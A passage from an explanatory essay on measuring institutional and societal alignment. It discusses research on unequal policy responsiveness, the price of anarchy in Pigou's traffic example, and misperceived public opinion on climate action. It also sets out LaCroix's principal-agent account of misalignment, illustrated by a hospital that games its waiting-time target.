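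A group can get the policies it wants without having influenced them, so these results don't flatly contradict Gilens and Page. Branham and colleagues found that even when the rich and middle-income majorities agreed, a policy was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if support was stronger among the rich. But by their count, a government that listened only to the affluent would still have given middle-income people most of what they wanted.

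The newest criticism concerns a step in Gilens's earlier analyses. To separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar, he looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

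| Policy | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 35% |

The rich prefer A and B more than the poor do, and the poor prefer C and D more than the rich do. From A to B, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of a law rises by 10. The same is true from C to D. So within each kind of policy, the chance of a law rises as much with support among the poor as with support among the rich. But if we fit a single straight line to all four policies, the chance of a law rises by 14 points for every 40-point rise in support among the rich and by only 2 points for the same rise among the poor, so the poor seem to have almost no influence.

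However, a government that followed the rich and slightly defied the poor would produce exactly the same table. Each chance in it equals 25, plus half the support among the rich, minus a quarter of the support among the poor. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't establish whether policy responds more to one income group than to another, but he finds that it responds to the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups. He had argued earlier, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, that where middle-income and rich people differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich.

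It also matters who counts as rich. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn together in Bakersfield, California. The data don't cover billionaires. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gelman asks Enns whether the political conclusion changes, since he strongly expects influence to rise steeply towards the very top. Enns agrees that it probably does, but says that a study of the 90th percentile can't show it. He thinks the correction matters because people who believe that politicians completely ignore them have little reason to take part in politics.

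Similar studies in Europe have also found that policy favours richer people. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) applied Gilens's approach to Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and found that policy matched the preferences of the affluent much better in all four. Enns's objection applies to this evidence wherever it relies on the same selection of policies. *Poor choices?* (Lindqvist, Persson and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using surveys from 32 European countries to compare each person's opinions with what their government did. Policy matched the opinions of people in the top tenth of incomes 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for people in the bottom tenth.

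Voting probably does not explain this difference. In the same surveys, 85.3 per cent of the highest income group said they had voted, compared with 72.5 per cent of the lowest, and richer people more often had their preferred party in government. But the difference remained after Lindqvist and colleagues allowed for both factors. Having one's preferred party in power improved the match by less than one percentage point. The cause may lie in what happens between elections, when interest groups lobby and politicians guess at what the public wants.

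A match between opinion and policy can also be a coincidence. If a government adopts three proposals in ten, someone who opposes every proposal will agree with the outcome 70 per cent of the time, even if no politician listens to them. Researchers can test only the proposals that pollsters asked about, so a reform that powerful people kept off the agenda may never appear in the data.

Matches between policy and public opinion are evidence about outcomes. The studies of influence come closer to measuring aims, since a government that responds to one group and not to another may be trying to please that group. But it may also be trying to please everyone and failing. American institutions make policy hard to change, and even changes that 80 per cent of the public supported happened only 43 per cent of the time. A figure like this alone can't show whether politicians don't care what the public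 wants or can't get a bill through Congress.

### What people lose by acting separately

A society can also disappoint people without anyone in power being at fault. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou discussed two roads between the same two towns. In the modern version of his example, one road is long but so wide that it always takes an hour. The other is short and narrow, and takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it.

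The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver has a reason to choose it. When they all do, *x* is 1 and everybody's journey takes an hour. Suppose that a traffic controller could tell each driver where to go. The average journey would then take

*x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1

hours, which is smallest when *x* is a half. Half the drivers take an hour, the other half take 30 minutes, and the average is three quarters of an hour. Nobody's journey is longer than before.

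The price of anarchy is the cost when people choose for themselves, divided by the lowest cost they could achieve together. If there is more than one stable outcome, the definition uses the worst. The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999. For Pigou's roads it is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any network of roads, as long as the delay on each road increases linearly with its traffic. If delays grow more steeply, the ratio can be arbitrarily high. For example, if the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full. The best arrangement puts about 79 per cent of drivers on it, for an average of 0.28 hours, but drivers choosing for themselves will still all take it, and their trips will last an hour, making the ratio about 3.5.

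In 2008, the physicists Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong estimated the price of anarchy by simulating traffic on the main roads of Boston, London and New York. They found that drivers who choose their own routes could spend up to about 30 per cent more time travelling than they need to.

These drivers all want to get home, which is a reasonable aim, but they lack a way to act together. A toll could provide one. If the toll on the narrow road equals the value of half an hour of a driver's time, drivers will divide evenly between the roads, because the time and toll together will then be worth an hour on either road. If the authorities share the revenue equally among all the drivers, each gets back the equivalent of a quarter of an hour and is better off than before.

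The price of anarchy measures coordination failure more directly than anything else considered here. Its great weakness is that we have to know how bad every outcome is for everybody, and also what the best outcome would be. We can do this for traffic, but nobody could do it for a whole nation. The calculation also takes people's aims for granted, so the ratio would still be 4/3 if the drivers were all on their way to a lynching.

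The price of anarchy also counts only the people whose choices are in the model. Suppose that two bakeries each earn 1 when they compete and would each earn 3 if they agreed to raise their prices. The price of anarchy for the bakers is 3, but their customers are better off when they compete. The rest of society may therefore want the price of anarchy within a group to be high.

### Mistaken beliefs about one another

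People often have a poor idea of what others want. In 2024 Peter Andre and three other economists published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked people whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country they thought would do so. 69 per cent said they would, but on average people guessed that 43 per cent of others would.

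An error like this can stop people from doing something that most of them want to do. Suppose someone is willing to pay as long as at least half of the country pays too. They will keep their money if they believe that 43 per cent of people will pay, but contribute if they learn that the figure is 69 per cent. A country full of such people could do nothing about the climate even though nobody in it was selfish. Politicians can also misjudge public opinion, which Lindqvist and colleagues list among the possible causes of unequal representation.

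People can tell an interviewer that they would pay without having to do it. If only 43 per cent would really hand over the money, then people are right about how others would behave, and the 69 per cent figure is too high. Some of the gap may also come from guesswork. People who have no idea often say a number near 50, so guesses will tend to be too low for anything popular. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the average guess was below 50.

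In a separate experiment in the United States, the same economists told some people how many Americans actually try to fight global warming or think that others should. These people became more willing to act and to support climate policies. This is a form of the counterfactual test, in which we supply the missing knowledge and see what changes. The result suggests that lack of knowledge is part of the problem, though it can't show how much people would do if everyone were correctly informed and had to pay.

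### Objectives, information and principals

It would help to know which kinds of misalignment these measures can detect. LaCroix, whose account of principals and agents appeared earlier, traces misalignment to objectives, information and principals.

A problem with objectives arises when an agent pursues a stand-in for what people want. LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will happen so that police can go there. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Arrests depend on where the police have been, so the software sends officers back to the districts they already patrol most. They make more arrests there, which seem to confirm the prediction.

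Information problems arise when the principal can't tell what the agent is like or what it is doing. A town that hires someone to build a bridge may not know beforehand whether the builder is competent, or may not be able to watch the work. Or it may see that the work is bad but be unable to prove it in court. Any of these problems can lead to a bad bridge, even if the town described the bridge it wanted in every detail.

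A third difficulty is that a system usually has more than one principal. The people who build, run, regulate or profit from it may want something different from the people who live with its effects. In the policing example, people in the districts that the software affects most have the least power to correct it.

These problems can occur separately, but solving one may make another worse. For instance, if the police consult more of the city's residents, they may find it harder to specify the software's goal.

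LaCroix is writing about AI, and sees an important difference between an AI system, which has only the objective that people give it, and human agents, who have their own interests before anyone employs them. When we apply the scheme to a human institution, "objectives" must therefore include what its officials want for themselves as well as any badly chosen targets.

| Measure | Main source of trouble it bears on | What it can detect |
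|---|---|---|
| Conflict score | Principals | Clashing aims among members, but no group aim, ability or outcome |
| Match between policy and opinion | Principals | Outcomes, and some evidence of whom a government is trying to please |
| Price of anarchy | Objectives, since each person leaves out the cost to others | Lack of ability to act together |
| Beliefs about others | Information | Lack of knowledge |

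Of these measures, the price of anarchy fits the idea of alignment least well, because LaCroix defines the alignment problem as one that arises when somebody delegates a task, and nobody has delegated anything to Pigou's drivers. We could treat the road authority as the agent and the drivers as its principals, but many coordination failures, such as overfishing on the high seas, have no authority in charge.

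Nyrup (2026) raises a related objection in a review of Travis LaCroix's book *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*. If a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, that is a terrible injustice, but Nyrup doubts that it makes sense to call it a problem of delegation, since part of what is wrong is that nobody ever gave the child a say. Nyrup would use "alignment" only for problems with objectives. That seems too narrow for judging societies, because we could not call a government misaligned if it perfectly carried out the wishes of a small elite. But Nyrup is right that an evaluation that covers only an institution's principals may leave out the people the institution harms most.

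None of the four measures directly tests whether an institution has replaced its real purpose with a stand-in. This is a serious gap because such a replacement led the hospital to turn away difficult patients, and it can lead a charity to value photographs of books more than reading.

### Evaluating one institution

We can measure alignment more easily for one institution than for a society. Suppose the government pays a hospital to keep its waiting times short. Each year, doctors refer 1,000 patients to the hospital, and these patients wait 20 weeks on average. The hospital then turns away the 100 who need the longest treatment, and the average wait for the other 900 falls to 12 weeks.

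An evaluator should first ask whose experience the official figure leaves out. If the 100 patients who were turned away end up waiting 60 weeks elsewhere, the average for all 1,000 is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 16.8 weeks.

This is still better than 20, although the sickest patients now wait three times as long as before. So the evaluator needs separate results for the patients the hospital treats, those it refuses, its staff, and the taxpayers who fund it. The evaluator also has to say which of these groups the hospital ought to serve and how to weigh them, and data can't settle those questions.

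The evaluator can next examine the target itself by asking what a manager who cared only about the target would do. Here, that manager would refuse difficult patients, so the evaluator knows to look for harm among them. Medical records from a small sample of patients, followed for several years, would show how poorly the waiting time reflects people's health.

A measure of alignment should also consider whether a nurse can report a dangerous decision without losing their job, and whether the patients who were refused learn why and can appeal. If only the managers can see the records, the hospital's good results may just mean that nobody else can find the bad ones.

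None of this yet shows what the hospital is trying to do. To find out, the evaluator could use the counterfactual test again by showing the managers what happened to the patients they refused, offering to cover no more than the cost of treating such patients, and seeing whether the hospital starts to accept them.

If the government pays every hospital for short waits, the hospitals may be in the same position as the two lift firms, and the fault then lies partly in the payment scheme. The staff may also have a coordination problem, in which most doctors dislike the policy but each thinks the others accept it. A confidential survey like Andre's, which asks doctors what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, would reveal this.

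Finally, the evaluator should ask whether the hospital's alignment with its patients is only implicit. If it is, the alignment may not last once the hospital has no competitors.

### Why a single score would mislead

LaCroix doubts that anyone can measure the degree of misalignment where objectives are complex. We would have to measure the gap between the stand-in and the real objective, and if we could do that reliably, we would use the same method to design a better stand-in. This is a reason to doubt that these measures could be added up to rank hospitals or even countries by alignment.

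LaCroix's argument goes a little too far, because a method can be good enough to check a target without being practical enough to replace it. The hospital can't follow every patient for five years before the government pays this month's bill, but a researcher can follow 50 of them and find out that something is wrong. The argument is stronger against a permanent official score, because once managers know which 50 patients the researcher is following, they are likely to give those patients better care than the rest.

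There is also no neutral way to combine people's preferences. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, propose a formula for how well a rule of behaviour serves a value such as safety. It averages how much better or worse things get, by the standard of that value, at each step the rule allows. They warn that when people's preferences differ, the way we combine them can greatly change the result. Suppose one health policy gives three regions benefits of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each region 6. The first has the larger total, 21 against 18, but the second does far more for the region that fares worst. Someone has to choose how to combine the benefits, as with the rankings in Arrow's theorem.

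Because the formula averages changes, a rule scores 0 for safety whether it keeps a safe car safe or leaves a wrecked car wrecked. A society that stayed free for a century could therefore get the same score as one that stayed enslaved for that long.

An average also hides which remedy is needed. One country might have a government that ignores the poor while its citizens understand each other well. Another might have a government that listens to everybody while its citizens wrongly believe they are alone in wanting reform. With suitable weights, both would score 5 out of 10. Publishing accurate opinion polls might transform the second country, but people in the first already know what the polls would show and need a way to make the government act on them.
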